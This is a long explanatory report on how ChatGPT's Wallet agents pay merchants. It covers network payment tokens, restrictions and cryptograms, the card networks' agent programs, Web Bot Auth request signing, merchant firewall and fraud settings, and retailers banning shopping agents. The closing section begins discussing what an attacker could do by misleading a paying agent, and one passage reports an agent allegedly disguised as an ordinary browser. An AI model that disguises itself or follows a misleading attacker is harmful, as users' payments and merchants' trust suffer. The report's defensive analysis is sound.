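The general method is public, but less is known about the Wallet's version. Neither the launch coverage nor the networks' developer guides establish whether a Wallet token works only once, or only for the approved merchant and amount.

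### The token requestor and the vault

The common rules for payment tokens come from EMVCo, a standards body owned by six card networks, including the Wallet's three partners. EMVCo published the first version of its tokenization framework in 2014, according to Worthington's *Guidance published on new ways EMV payment tokens can be used*.

In the framework, a "token requestor" asks for tokens and a "token service provider" issues them. The requestor can be a shop, a card issuer or a payment processor, among others. According to *Evolution of payment tokenization*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, the requestor has to register with the provider, meet its requirements and get an ID. It can then request tokens through the provider's software interface.

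For the Wallet, the card network acts as the token service provider. The requestor is probably OpenAI, or the payment processor that collected the card details at sign-up and acts for OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't need the full card number to make the request, since it could pass on the card reference it got from the processor.

The network keeps a heavily protected database, called a vault, that records which token belongs to which card. It normally picks the token at random instead of calculating it from the real card number, so a thief has no formula to reverse. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS apply to EMVCo Payment Tokens?* confirms that nobody can feasibly work out the real number from the token alone. (The council sets security rules for companies that handle card data.) When the bank replaces a lost card, the network can link the existing token to the new number in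 the vault.

Tokens create a problem for merchants, who often use card numbers to recognize returning customers. Someone who pays with the plastic card in March and a token in April looks like two people. The framework addresses this with a payment account reference, which the Berlin Group's *Tokenisation* lists among the new data fields. The reference stays the same for an account whichever token the customer uses, and nobody can pay with it.

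### Restrictions on a token

A payment token would offer limited protection if it worked everywhere the real card did. EMVCo (2024) therefore describes "domain restriction controls", which limit a token to a particular device, merchant or use. The Berlin Group, a European payment standards body, also mentions limits by transaction type, date range and sales channel. Neither list includes limits on the amount, but Mastercard's guidance on AI agents does.

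The network enforces a restriction by comparing the vault record with the payment message from the merchant's side. If they don't match, the network can decline the payment before it reaches the issuer. Strict limits can block purchases the user wants.

| Restriction | What the network checks | How it could block a legitimate purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The merchant's ID in the payment message | The shop charges cards through a parent company with a different ID |
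| Amount | The charge against the limit | Shipping costs rise after the network issues the token |
| Time | When the request arrives | The merchant waits to charge the card until the item ships |
| Number of uses | Earlier charges to the same token | The order ships in two boxes and the merchant charges for each |
| Agent | The token requestor's ID and any proof of the agent's identity | An ordinary checkout form has no field for the proof |

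Restrictions of this kind can't check which items are sold, because an ordinary consumer card payment doesn't list them. The network could refuse a $140 charge on a token limited to $66.30, but it couldn't detect that the shop had packed a different product at the same price.

### One-time codes

A one-time code can prevent a copied token from being used again at the same shop for the same amount. The merchant and amount restrictions alone would allow the second payment.

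In EMVCo's framework, this code is called a cryptogram. A phone or the network calculates it from the token, a secret key and something that changes with every payment, such as a counter. When the payment arrives, the network checks the cryptogram with the key and refuses one that it has already accepted. Someone who copies the token and its cryptogram can't calculate the next one without the key.

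A full cryptogram is too long for an ordinary checkout form, which has room only for a three- or four-digit security code. One solution is to shorten the result and use it as the security code. In simplified form, the calculation is:

security code = F(secret key, token, time period) mod 1,000

F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and "mod 1,000" keeps only the last three digits. If the time period is ten minutes, a code copied at noon will probably be useless by one o'clock. A thief can also guess a code this short. Each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, or 1 in 10,000 with American Express's four-digit codes, so the network has to block a token after a few wrong codes.

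The launch reports mention that each Wallet token has a security code, but not whether the code changes or expires. It could be fixed, like the code on a plastic card. Even then, the token should have some protection, because the PCI Security Standards Council requires payment tokens to have a changing cryptogram, sufficient restrictions on use, or both. This requirement should apply to the Wallet, since Park reports that OpenAI's developer guide describes what merchants receive as a network token.

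### Why an ordinary checkout form accepts the token

A checkout form usually checks that a card number has the right length, starts with digits that belong to a card network the shop accepts, and ends in the correct check digit. These checks don't establish whether the number is a real card number. A payment token passes them because the network generates it in the same format.

The form verifies the check digit with the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total must be divisible by 10. Developers often test payment forms with the number 4111 1111 1111 1111. Doubling changes the 4 to 8 and seven of the 1s to 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight digits add 8, for a total of 30, so the form accepts the number. If someone types a 2 at the end by mistake, the total is 31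 and the form rejects it.

The network also has to recognize tokens when they come back, so it reserves ranges of numbers for them, as the Berlin Group describes, and marks those ranges in the tables that payment companies use to route payments. Mastercard's merchant guide, *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, therefore says that merchants don't need to change their forms or payment software to accept tokens from agents.

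Google's Chrome browser has also been able to enter substitute numbers into ordinary forms for some US cards since 2022.

Many US shops ask for the billing address along with the token, and the issuer may compare its house number and ZIP code with the ones on file. For a gift, the dot has to enter the recipient's address for delivery and the cardholder's for billing. If it mixes them up, the payment may fail even though the token is valid.

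### Following the $66.30 order

The steps below follow the gift order from OpenAI's demonstration, paid with a Visa card. The card numbers, codes and times are invented, and steps 2 and 3 show one plausible way the Wallet could get its token.

1. **Approval.** At 7:42 p.m. the user approves the $66.30 order with Face ID. The selected card's real number ends in 4821.
2. **Token request.** OpenAI, or a processor acting for it, asks Visa for a token for this card. The request may include the merchant and the amount, which Visa would need if it were to restrict the token to this order.
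3. **Token.** Visa creates a token ending in 7306, with the security code 518 and the expiration date 11/29. It links the token to the real card number in its vault and sends back the token, code and date.
4. **Checkout.** The dot types these details into the merchant's form, adds the billing address and places the order. If the cart expired while the dot was waiting for approval, it has to fill the cart again first.
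5. **Authorization request.** The merchant's processor sends a request for $66.30 through the merchant's bank to Visa. The request contains the token, its expiration date and security code, the amount and the merchant's ID.
6. **Translation.** Visa recognizes the number as a token and finds its record in the vault. It checks the code, the date and any restrictions, then replaces the number ending in 7306 with the one ending in 4821 and forwards the request to the user's bank. It can also tell the bank that the buyer used a token and who requested it.
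7. **Authorization.** The bank checks the account and scores the purchase for fraud. It sets aside $66.30 of the user's credit and replies with the approval code 042917.
8. **Reply.** Visa puts the token back in place of the real number and returns the answer through the merchant's bank and processor. The merchant confirms the order, and the dot tells the user that the purchase went through.

The card network translates the token into the card number again during settlement, when the merchant submits the final $66.30 under it. So the vault has to keep even a single-purchase token after the first charge.

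With an American Express card, the same company usually does the work in both steps 6 and 7.

If any of the checks fails, the dot may see only a message that the shop couldn't process the card. It can't tell from that message whether the user had too little credit, the dot entered the wrong ZIP code or the network enforced a restriction. The bank's reply may also get lost after it authorizes the charge. The dot would then see an error although the user's account shows a pending charge, so the user should check the bank's app before letting the dot try again. A strictly single-use token would help, because the network would refuse a second charge to it.

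The payment messages in steps 5 to 8 don't contain the user's instructions or the result of the Face ID check. The issuer can tell, at most, that the payment used an agent's token. The card networks' agent programs are largely an attempt to supply this missing information.

### The networks' agent programs

The three programs are Visa Intelligent Commerce, Mastercard Agent Pay and American Express Agentic Commerce Experiences, or ACE. According to Mastercard's guide, all three give agents tokens and require certification before an agent can use them. An agent must verify its users, avoid handling real card numbers, follow privacy rules and accurately record what the user asked for. Merchants can then look up certified agents in a registry.

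The programs also let an agent tell a merchant which customer it is shopping for. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* explains that in the Visa and Mastercard versions, the agent's request includes a signed identity record. A shop that supports these records can still apply the customer's loyalty discount. Mastercard competes with the other two companies in its comparison and covers its own tools in the most detail.

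#### Visa Intelligent Commerce

Visa announced its agreement with OpenAI on June 10, 2026, at the Visa Payments Forum in San Francisco. Visa (2026) promised to supply tokens "bound to specific agents and use cases", along with authorization, fraud monitoring and a way to identify agents. Users and businesses would be able to set spending limits, restrict types of merchant and require approval for certain purchases.

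Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the two companies did not yet know exactly what their partnership would look like for users. One idea was to let OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, buy computing services on its own within limits the user set. The Wallet followed five months later and is more cautious, because the user approves every purchase.

A token that only ChatGPT's agents can use, and only for online shopping, would meet Visa's promise to bind tokens to an agent and a use case. It could still pay any online merchant any amount up to the card's limit. Visa's description allows stricter limits but doesn't commit the company to applying them to every token.

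Binding a token to an agent is difficult at an ordinary checkout. The payment reaches Visa through the merchant's bank, so Visa can't see who typed the number, though it knows who requested the token. If the token needs a fresh security code that only OpenAI can request, a correct code suggests that the payment began with OpenAI. It doesn't prove that the agent entered the code, since someone else could have copied it moments earlier.

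Visa was still changing its system when it signed the agreement. Visa executive Jack Forestell told Fortune that the company was modifying its "whole token framework and data capture process". He was discussing purchases in which the customer's intent was clear and the merchant did its part, but something went wrong in between. The tokens Visa supplied for the Wallet in November may therefore differ in some details from the June description.

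#### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard calls its version "agentic tokens". When a charge uses one, the issuer can see that an agent is buying and judge the purchase differently. For example, an order placed at 4 a.m. may be less suspicious if an agent placed it.

For the same reason, Mastercard says agents may not pay with a card the user has saved at a shop, even if they have signed in to the user's account. The issuer would see an ordinary saved-card payment and couldn't apply its rules for agents. A dot that follows Mastercard's rule would use the Wallet at such a shop. But Mastercard tells merchants they don't have to do anything because the agents manage the restriction, so compliance depends on the agent's software.

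According to Mastercard's guide, the tokens "may be single-use, merchant-specific, or time-limited depending on the authorization", and they may also be limited by amount. An agent that is about to pay holds a working token, and what a thief could do with it depends on which of these optional limits apply. Mastercard therefore overstates the protection when it claims that nobody can fraudulently reuse the tokens agents submit and that a compromised agent "yields no usable payment data".

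Mastercard is also developing Verifiable Intent, a signed record of who the user is, what the user told the agent to do and what the agent bought. It published the first version with Google in March 2026. The record uses selective disclosure, so each company sees only the parts it needs. Roughly speaking, a function combines each detail, such as the delivery address, with its own random value to produce a short fingerprint, and the signature covers the fingerprints. To reveal a detail, the holder shares it along with its random value, and the recipient checks that the two produce the signed fingerprint. The other details stay hidden, but nobody can change them without invalidating the record.

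Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* describes an even closer match for the Wallet's approval, in shops that take orders from agents directly through software instead of a web page. In its sample code, the agent sends the merchant a payment token and a record of the user's purchase intent. The record includes the merchant, items, total, delivery details and the authorization's expiry time. The merchant's system compares the cart with this record before it charges the card.

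That would catch many of the changes that are supposed to trigger a new approval in the Wallet. But a dot at an ordinary checkout only fills in the form, which has no place for such a record. OpenAI would have to send the record to the network separately, and the network could check the merchant and total against the charge, but not the items. In the sample, the summary of the user's instructions is also written by the agent, so an agent that misunderstood the user could record its misunderstanding as the user's request, and better signatures wouldn't prevent that.

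#### American Express ACE

American Express released its ACE tools for developers in April 2026. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, called the Wallet the first ACE integration, according to Newsroom America. Mastercard is a partner in the Wallet, but the launch coverage doesn't mention its Agent Pay program by name, so the link between that program and the Wallet is less clear.

ACE starts with account linking, in which cardholders use the Amex app to authorize a particular agent. They can later see every linked agent and any outstanding purchases in the app. If the Wallet uses this feature, ChatGPT should appear there after the user adds a card.

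A service called Intent Intelligence records and checks what the cardholder wants to buy, then provides signals to help decide whether a payment is legitimate. Because American Express is usually both the network and the issuer, it can compare this information with the customer's account and spending history without passing it to a separate bank. Visa and Mastercard have to send the information to thousands of banks, each of which has to decide how to use it.

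This makes it easier to link a purchase to the user's instructions on American Express than on the other two networks. It doesn't show that the Wallet sends American Express the full review screen, or that the company would decline a charge that differs by a few dollars from the total on that screen.

### Is a Wallet token single-use or locked to the order?

The available accounts don't explain how the card network issues the token or charges the card. The table separates what they report about the Wallet from what the networks describe for their agent programs in general.

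| Property of the token | ChatGPT Wallet | The networks' agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own number, security code and expiration date | Yes | The token replaces the card number; details vary |
| Network provides it after the user approves the purchase | Yes | Depends on what the user has authorized |
| Tied to the agent | Promised in Visa's June agreement, not confirmed for the finished product | Yes, according to Visa |
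| Works only once | Not established | Possible, according to Mastercard |
| Works only at the approved merchant | Not established | Possible, according to Mastercard |
| Works only for the approved amount | Not established | Possible, according to Mastercard |
| Expires within minutes or hours | Not established | Possible, according to Mastercard |

*What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) calls the tokens "per-transaction", which is the best hint that they are single-use. The evidence is weak because the post is a commentary on a CNBC report, and the phrase could mean only that the user gets a token for each purchase, not that the network will reject a token the second time it is used.

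The timing doesn't show whether every order gets a new number, either. Pogorelec and Constantin both report that the network issues the token after the approval. That would be expected if each order got a new number, but it could also describe a system that, like Apple Pay, keeps one token for each card and supplies only a new security code each time. In such a system the number is reusable, but someone who copied it along with an old code couldn't use them to pay.

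Subscriptions are a reason to doubt that every Wallet token is strictly single-use. The review screen can show recurring terms, so the Wallet apparently allows repeat charges. If a user approves a $12 monthly plan, the merchant needs some way to collect the second $12. The network could reasonably allow renewals that refer back to the first payment while refusing any other new charge, or issue a different kind of token for subscriptions. In either case, "single-use" would need some explanation.

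Even one-time purchases can involve several payment requests. Some merchants first check a card with a request for $0 or $1. If the network counted that check as the token's only use, the real charge would fail. A merchant might also split the $66.30 order into charges of $40 and $26.30 because the items ship separately. A sensible limit would allow both charges and refuse any that would take the total above $66.30.

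The evidence that the token is locked to the merchant and amount is even weaker. The Wallet's terms limit the approval to the order on the review screen, which restricts what OpenAI may buy but doesn't require Visa to decline a larger charge. If the merchant requested $76.30 on a token with no amount limit, the network could pass the request on and the bank could authorize it, even though the user had approved only $66.30.

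The Shared Payment Token in Instant Checkout did have such a lock. A network could apply similar limits to a token at an ordinary checkout if it received the order details in advance. Identifying the merchant may be the hard part, because the dot has the website's address, while the payment message contains a merchant ID that may belong to a marketplace or a parent company. Limiting the amount should be easier, since the network can compare the approved total directly with the charge.

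The token most likely has a short-lived or one-time security code, and perhaps a cap on the amount. This is only a guess based on what the networks can do and what would work at existing checkouts. Until OpenAI or a network confirms the limits, it is safer to assume that a Wallet token could be charged more than once or for more than the approved total, and to turn on the issuer's alerts for every purchase.

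If a user's receipts for two Wallet purchases with the same card show the same last four digits, the network is almost certainly reusing the token's number, since the last four digits of two random numbers would match only about once in 10,000 times. If the digits differ, the network probably issued a new number for the second purchase, though the first number may still work.

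## Getting the payment through the merchant's website

Even with a valid payment token, the dot has to get past the shop's bot defenses, and the order has to pass a fraud check, before the sale can go through. Shops spent years building both to stop automated buyers, such as programs that buy up concert tickets or test stolen card numbers with small purchases.

Pogorelec reports that OpenAI acknowledges some websites may unintentionally block agent purchases, and fraud systems may flag legitimate orders, which are then declined or cancelled. The company published a guide for merchants, the Commerce Partner Playbook, alongside the Wallet to help them prevent this.

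### How a purchase fails

| What goes wrong | What the user notices | What the merchant notices |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall blocks the dot on arrival | The dot can't open the shop, and no approval request arrives | One more blocked visit in the security log |
| The site blocks the dot when it submits the order | The purchase fails after the user has already passed Face ID | An abandoned cart |
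| The risk system declines the payment | A message that the shop couldn't process the card | A declined payment with a high fraud score |
| The risk system cancels the order later | A confirmation, then a cancellation email; the pending charge may take days to disappear | A flagged order, and perhaps a complaint |

A failure is easiest to recognize when the website blocks the agent on arrival. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, a reporter asked an earlier OpenAI agent to buy dental chews for a puppy, and it couldn't do anything on Amazon. Failures later in the process are more confusing because the user has approved the purchase and may reasonably think it went through.

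A false decline occurs when a risk system refuses a legitimate purchase. Merchants find false declines hard to count because a refused genuine order looks the same in their records as a refused fraudulent one. A merchant may count both as prevented fraud, and nobody corrects the mistake unless the genuine customer complains.

A dot's order can easily look fraudulent. *Agentic Commerce*, from Forter, one of the fraud-prevention companies working with OpenAI, lists device and behavior signals, network patterns and past transactions as the evidence its system analyzes. The dot's device is a cloud computer that the customer has never used at this shop. The dot may fill in the form without a human typist's pauses and corrections. Its internet address belongs to a data center, and if many dots share that address, dozens of cards will seem to be in use from one place, as happens when a criminal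 tests stolen card numbers. The token may also be new to the shop, and a gift order goes to an unfamiliar address.

### What the Playbook asks merchants to do

Merchants start by providing product information that agents can read. Mastercard's guide suggests that merchants check that agents can find the return policy and that buttons have names in the page's code. Without such a name, software may not recognize a button that shows only a picture of a shopping cart. Mastercard also suggests triggering errors on purpose, such as an invalid payment or a sold-out item, to see whether the agent recovers.

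The merchant then has to let the agent access its website. Many merchants deliver their pages to visitors through a content delivery network (CDN), such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which often also runs the firewall that filters out unwanted traffic. The Playbook asks merchants to make sure that both the CDN and the firewall recognize Web Bot Auth, a method by which automated visitors sign their requests.

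OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives the settings for several providers. Shops hosted on Vercel don't need to change anything. On Cloudflare, the merchant sets "dots, OpenAI" to "Allow", while on Akamai the merchant first has to create a custom category of bots. Merchants who search these menus for "Wallet" will probably find nothing, because Akamai and the security company HUMAN list this traffic as "ChatGPT Agent", and Cloudflare's custom firewall rules still call it "ChatGPT Operator", after the 2025 product.

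If the firewall still blocks the dot, an intermediate server may be removing the signature before the firewall can check it. A rule may also let the dot view product pages but block it at login or checkout. OpenAI encourages HUMAN's customers to allow verified agents in both places.

Next come the risk systems. According to Park, the Playbook tells merchants to check that these systems read the user signals in the Forwarded header. A header is a line of information that accompanies a web request. The Forwarded header is a standard one that lets an intermediary pass on details of the original visitor, usually the internet address:

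`Forwarded: for=203.0.113.7`

The user's address is therefore the most likely signal. Suppose the buyer of the herb set lives in Ohio and the dot's computer is in Virginia. The header may let the risk system see that the order comes from someone near home, instead of leaving it to compare the Ohio billing address with only a data center in Virginia. But anyone can write such a header, so a shop should trust it only when the request also has a valid signature from OpenAI.

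Some systems refuse an order if they don't get the buyer's IP address. CartAI, which builds checkout software for agents, described one case in *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*. A purchase on Shopify worked until the last step, when Shopify rejected it with the message "Missing required buyer IP header", although CartAI had tried several ways of supplying the address. CartAI used a direct software connection, so a dot on a web page wouldn't necessarily get the same error.

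Finally, the merchant has to coordinate with its payment and fraud companies. OpenAI is working with the processors Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe, and with the fraud vendors Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd. A merchant that uses one of these companies should still ask how that company handles orders from dots. The firewall may identify a visitor as a verified dot, but a different company scoring the payment won't know that unless someone passes the result on.

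A merchant that updates its firewall to let the dot in, but not its risk system, could make things worse for customers. When the firewall blocked the dot from the site, the user lost little. Once the dot can get in, the user may review the order, pass Face ID and receive a confirmation, and then have the risk system cancel the purchase the next morning.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Sites have traditionally recognized friendly bots by their internet addresses or by a name the bot sends with its request. *OpenAI Use Case*, Panero's presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, explained why neither method suited ChatGPT's agent. Lists of addresses change often, and anyone can copy a name. Signed requests are harder to fake, but sites had to set up each agent's key by hand. Web Bot Auth lets sites look up the keys instead.

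The signature relies on a pair of keys, as passkeys do, but these belong to OpenAI and not to the user's phone. When a dot opens the page for an $80 lamp, it works as follows:

1. OpenAI has already created the two keys and published the public one in a directory on chatgpt.com.
2. OpenAI's software collects the main facts about the request, including the shop's domain, the page's path and the sender's name. It adds the current time and an expiry time, then signs everything with the private key.
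3. The request goes to the shop with three extra headers. One contains the signature, another lists what the signature covers, and the third names chatgpt.com as the sender.
4. The shop or its CDN gets the public key from the directory. It can keep a copy for later requests.
5. It uses the key to check the signature and makes sure that the request hasn't expired. If someone has changed the path or forged the sender's name, the check fails.
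6. The shop applies its own policy. It might let the dot browse and buy, limit how many pages it can open per minute, or block it.

The shop also needs to decide in advance which senders it trusts, because a valid signature only proves which domain a request came from. A criminal can register a domain, publish a key there and sign requests correctly.

Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a real request from August 2025, which expired one hour after OpenAI's software signed it. The request contained a nonce, a random value that lets a site notice when someone sends the same request twice. A site that didn't record the nonces it received could accept a stolen copy of the request until it expired.

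The signature in Castle's example covered the domain, path, request type and sender, but not the contents of a submitted form. When a dot places an order, the form contains the quantity, delivery address and payment token. Ordinary web encryption protects these on their way to the shop, so an outsider can't easily change one lamp to three. But if the shop and the user later disagree about the quantity, a signature like this can't show how many the dot ordered.

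*For Cloudflare merchants* describes an experimental Web Bot Auth tool that also checks whether anyone has altered the body of a message and sets separate limits for each agent. The tool is for shops that offer agents a direct software connection, so it wouldn't help with an ordinary checkout page.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's systems. It doesn't show who the user is, whether the user approved the order or whether the dot understood the request. It also doesn't show whether the dot is paying with the Wallet or with a card saved at the shop.

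If a thief who subscribes to ChatGPT gets a stolen card past the bank's verification, or signs in to someone else's shop account, the dot's requests will still carry valid signatures. A shop should therefore use the signature to decide whether to let the dot in, and still check the payment for fraud. Mastercard likewise advises merchants to put orders from agents it has certified through their usual fraud protections.

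### The card networks' registries

With Web Bot Auth alone, each shop has to judge whether an agent's maker is trustworthy. A shop can manage that when the maker is OpenAI, but it is harder with a startup the shop has never heard of. The card networks offer to do this vetting for shops.

Mastercard says the merchant verifies the agent's Web Bot Auth signature and then looks the agent up in the registry of certified agents, either directly or through its CDN. A certified agent can still order the wrong item, because these checks don't cover the purchase itself.

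Visa's version is the Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced with Cloudflare in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signed request, but the merchant checks the key against those of agents Visa has approved. The signature also includes a label showing whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. A shop could let many agents compare lamps but admit only approved ones to the checkout. The agent can add signed information about the customer and the payment, which an ordinary Web Bot Auth signature doesn't provide. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* lists Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay as Visa's partners in the protocol.

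OpenAI's firewall instructions refer only to the keys on chatgpt.com. A merchant who follows them trusts OpenAI directly, without relying on Visa's or Mastercard's vetting.

### Blocking every bot or admitting verified agents

A shop has to weigh the sales it could gain from agents against the fraud they might bring. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A shop sells an $80 lamp and earns $24 on each. In one month it receives 10,000 automated checkout attempts. Of these, 9,600 have no signature, and the shop assumes they are malicious. The other 400 come from verified agents, and 4 of those are fraudulent.

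If the shop blocks all 10,000, it also turns away 396 genuine customers. Suppose a quarter of them come back and buy the lamp themselves. If the shop admits verified agents instead, its risk system wrongly declines 20 genuine orders and misses all 4 fraudulent ones. Each fraudulent order costs the shop $76, which is $56 for the lamp plus a $20 fee.

| | Block all automated checkouts | Admit verified agents |
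|---|---|---|
| Unsigned attempts blocked | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Sales to genuine customers | 99 | 376 |
| Profit on those sales | $2,376 | $9,024 |
| Losses from fraud | $0 | $304 |
| Result | $2,376 | $8,720 |

The shop gains $6,344 by admitting verified agents. If the number of genuine sales stayed the same, 88 fraudulent orders would cancel that gain.

Whether the shop should block agents depends heavily on its profit margin. If it earned only $4 on each lamp, a fraudulent order would cost it $96, and 12 of them would be enough to make blocking the better choice. An electronics shop with thin margins therefore has more reason to be careful than a candle shop. The choice also depends on how many customers return after their agents are blocked. If nearly all of them did, the shop would gain little by admitting agents.

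A shop can also set different rules for different products. It could let dots buy lamps but require a human for a limited release of sneakers, because even honest agents could buy up the stock before most people had opened the page.

### What tests have found

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the share of approved Wallet purchases that go through. The available tests involve other agents or other ways of connecting to shops, and several come from companies that sell help with the problems they found.

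*We Let Perplexity Buy From Our Store. Here Is What Broke* has the most detailed numbers. Idukki, the company behind it, sells software to online shops. It let Perplexity's AI shopping agent buy from a clothing shop for 14 days in April. The agent got its product data through direct software connections and paid through Stripe. About 28 percent of the sessions that reached the cart ended in a purchase (318 of 1,142).

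Human shoppers also abandon around 70 percent of their carts, according to a commonly cited industry average. Idukki logged 96 faults that needed an engineer's attention, so at least 728 sessions ended with neither a purchase nor a recorded fault. Some of those users may have changed their minds.

| Fault | Number | Would it affect a dot using the Wallet? |
|---|---|---|
| The item sold out before checkout | 37 | Yes, and waiting for the user's approval adds to the risk |
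| The agent didn't select a size | 24 | Less likely, because the product page normally asks for one |
| Tax and shipping changed the total | 19 | Less likely, because the dot can read the final total before it requests approval |
| The agent gave the wrong return policy | 8 | Yes, if it guesses instead of reading the policy |
| The agent timed out waiting for the bank's confirmation | 8 | Less likely, because these were European cards and the Wallet accepts only US ones |

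None of the 96 faults was a firewall block, but the shop had given the agent access and a way to identify itself, so this isn't evidence that blocks are rare. The test shows what can go wrong after a merchant has dealt with its firewall. Idukki also reports that customers returned 4.1 percent of the agent's orders, compared with 7.8 percent of direct orders. The lower rate is encouraging, but people who shop through Perplexity may differ from the shop's other customers.

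The evidence from QAwerk, a software-testing company, is weaker than the headlines suggest. Search Engine Journal's *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn’t The Hard Part* says QAwerk's testing shows that checkouts aren't ready for agents, but it doesn't give the number of tests or a failure rate. QAwerk's founder, Konstantin Klyagin, told the author that he hadn't seen a verified case of an agent causing a client's checkout to fail.

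Klyagin described a fault that could stop an agent. On a client project called Pridefit, two parts of the sales process kept separate copies of the same subscription plans, with slightly different prices. A person might refresh the page or not notice, but an agent could choose a plan at one price and get stuck when the checkout used another. QAwerk fixed the problem by keeping the data in one place. Klyagin argues that agents will make ordinary bugs like this one more damaging.

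He recommends that shops send their checkout many requests at once, compare the product data that software reads from different parts of the site, and make sure refunds go through on the first attempt. He also warns that a badly designed checkout may create two orders if an agent repeats a request after a late reply, as a dot might when the bank's answer gets lost.

Other tests are more pessimistic and less informative. Crazy Egg's *We Tested 120+ AI Shopping Prompts* uses 1,100 website audits to argue that most online shops aren't ready for agents. Crazy Egg sells tools for improving websites, and auditing a site isn't the same as trying to buy something there. Retail Week's *ChatGPT agent mode on trial* tested an earlier ChatGPT agent on typical shopping tasks at British retailers, including Sainsbury's and Wickes, and also found most of them unprepared.

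These tests make it plausible that many purchases by dots will fail at first, but they can't be used to estimate how many. A better test would have dots and people try to buy the same products from the same shops with the same cards, and record where each purchase stopped. It would also need to follow the orders for several days, because a risk system may cancel an order after it has been confirmed.

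### Shops that ban agents

The Playbook can help a merchant that blocks dots by accident, but some companies block agents on purpose. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, Amazon also plans to block OpenAI's and Google's agents.

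The week the Wallet launched, United Airlines announced a policy that restricts agents on its website and app. Steele reports that the policy also covers agents that reach United through travel agencies and comparison sites. Airlines have fought for years against software that copies their fares.

Amazon has some good reasons for caution. An agent that signs in with a customer's password can see past orders and addresses, and when it buys the wrong thing, the customer may well complain to Amazon. But Amazon also earns more than $50 billion a year from advertising, much of it from sponsored products in search results, and those ads have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable lamp. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon's security argument is also less convincing because its own agent, Buy for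 Me, makes purchases on other companies' websites.

*Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify welcomed Muse, while Amazon banned it. Shopify makes most of its money from merchants' subscriptions and payments, so it benefits from a sale whether a person or an agent places the order. It still wants to know who is visiting. According to Shopify's *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth*, agents should sign their requests, and their makers can apply for higher limits on how many requests the agents can send.

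In the main court case so far, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Perplexity's web browser, Comet, which has a built-in agent. Amazon accused Perplexity of violating computer fraud laws by sending the agent into customers' accounts without Amazon's permission, and of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acts for its user and should have the same rights as that user, and that Amazon mainly wanted to keep showing people ads.

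In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon. The judge thought Amazon was likely to win its argument that the customer's permission wasn't enough to give the agent access. An appeals court temporarily suspended the order about a week later, and neither decision settled the case.

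If other courts adopt the judge's reasoning, a dot may have no legal right to shop on Amazon even if a user gives it their password. OpenAI is less vulnerable than Perplexity to the complaint about disguise because its agents sign their requests. The signature also makes a ban easy to enforce, since the Cloudflare setting that admits dots can also block them.

A user can't get around such a ban by approving the purchase again or adding another card. They can ask the dot to find the item at a different shop, or buy it themselves.

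## What the agent can and cannot reach, and what a misled agent could still do

By the end of a purchase, a dot has handled the user's name, home address and order, and has paid with a working payment token. The Wallet withholds only the real card number. An attacker who misleads the dot can therefore still do harm, though less than if they had the card number.

### Who can see what

The table follows a single Wallet purchase. The merchant usually has its own processor, so "payment processor" in the table means the company that collects the card details at sign-up. "Unclear" means neither OpenAI nor the card networks appear to have publicly settled the point.

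| | Dot | OpenAI | Payment processor | Card network | Issuer | Merchant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real card number | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment token | Pays with it; unclear whether the model reads the digits | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes, or its own processor does |
| Last four digits of the real card | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Items and total | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Total yes, items unclear | Total yes, items unclear | Yes |
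| Delivery address | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Face or fingerprint data | No* | No* | No* | No* | No* | No* |
| Purchase history | Unclear | Approvals yes; unclear for how long | Unclear | Charges to the card | Charges to the card | Orders at its own shop |

\* If the check runs on the user's device. For any other kind of check, unclear.

OpenAI's entries for the card number, the last four digits and the face data are based on Park's summary of the Wallet's privacy notice and terms, and on the assumption that the user enters the card only in the secure form, never in the chat.

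The first two columns overlap because the dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so whatever the dot types passes through the company's systems. But OpenAI can hold information, such as the last four digits, without giving it to the model.

The bank may learn more than it used to if the networks' agent programs pass on order details, such as that the customer spent the $66.30 on a herb gift set. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said which details it sends for Wallet purchases.

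A dot's access to purchase history depends on what it remembers and where it can sign in. A dot signed in to a shop account can usually open past orders there, including gifts and old addresses, and the Wallet has no control over that access.

### Does the model read the token's digits?

OpenAI promises that agents pay without access to the user's "actual card details", but this doesn't cover the token, which is a substitute for those details. Park writes that the dot fills in the merchant's checkout page with the token, but this could describe two quite different designs.

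In the simpler design, the model receives the card number as text and types it into the form, just as it types the delivery address. In the other design, the model only requests the payment, and separate software enters the card number.

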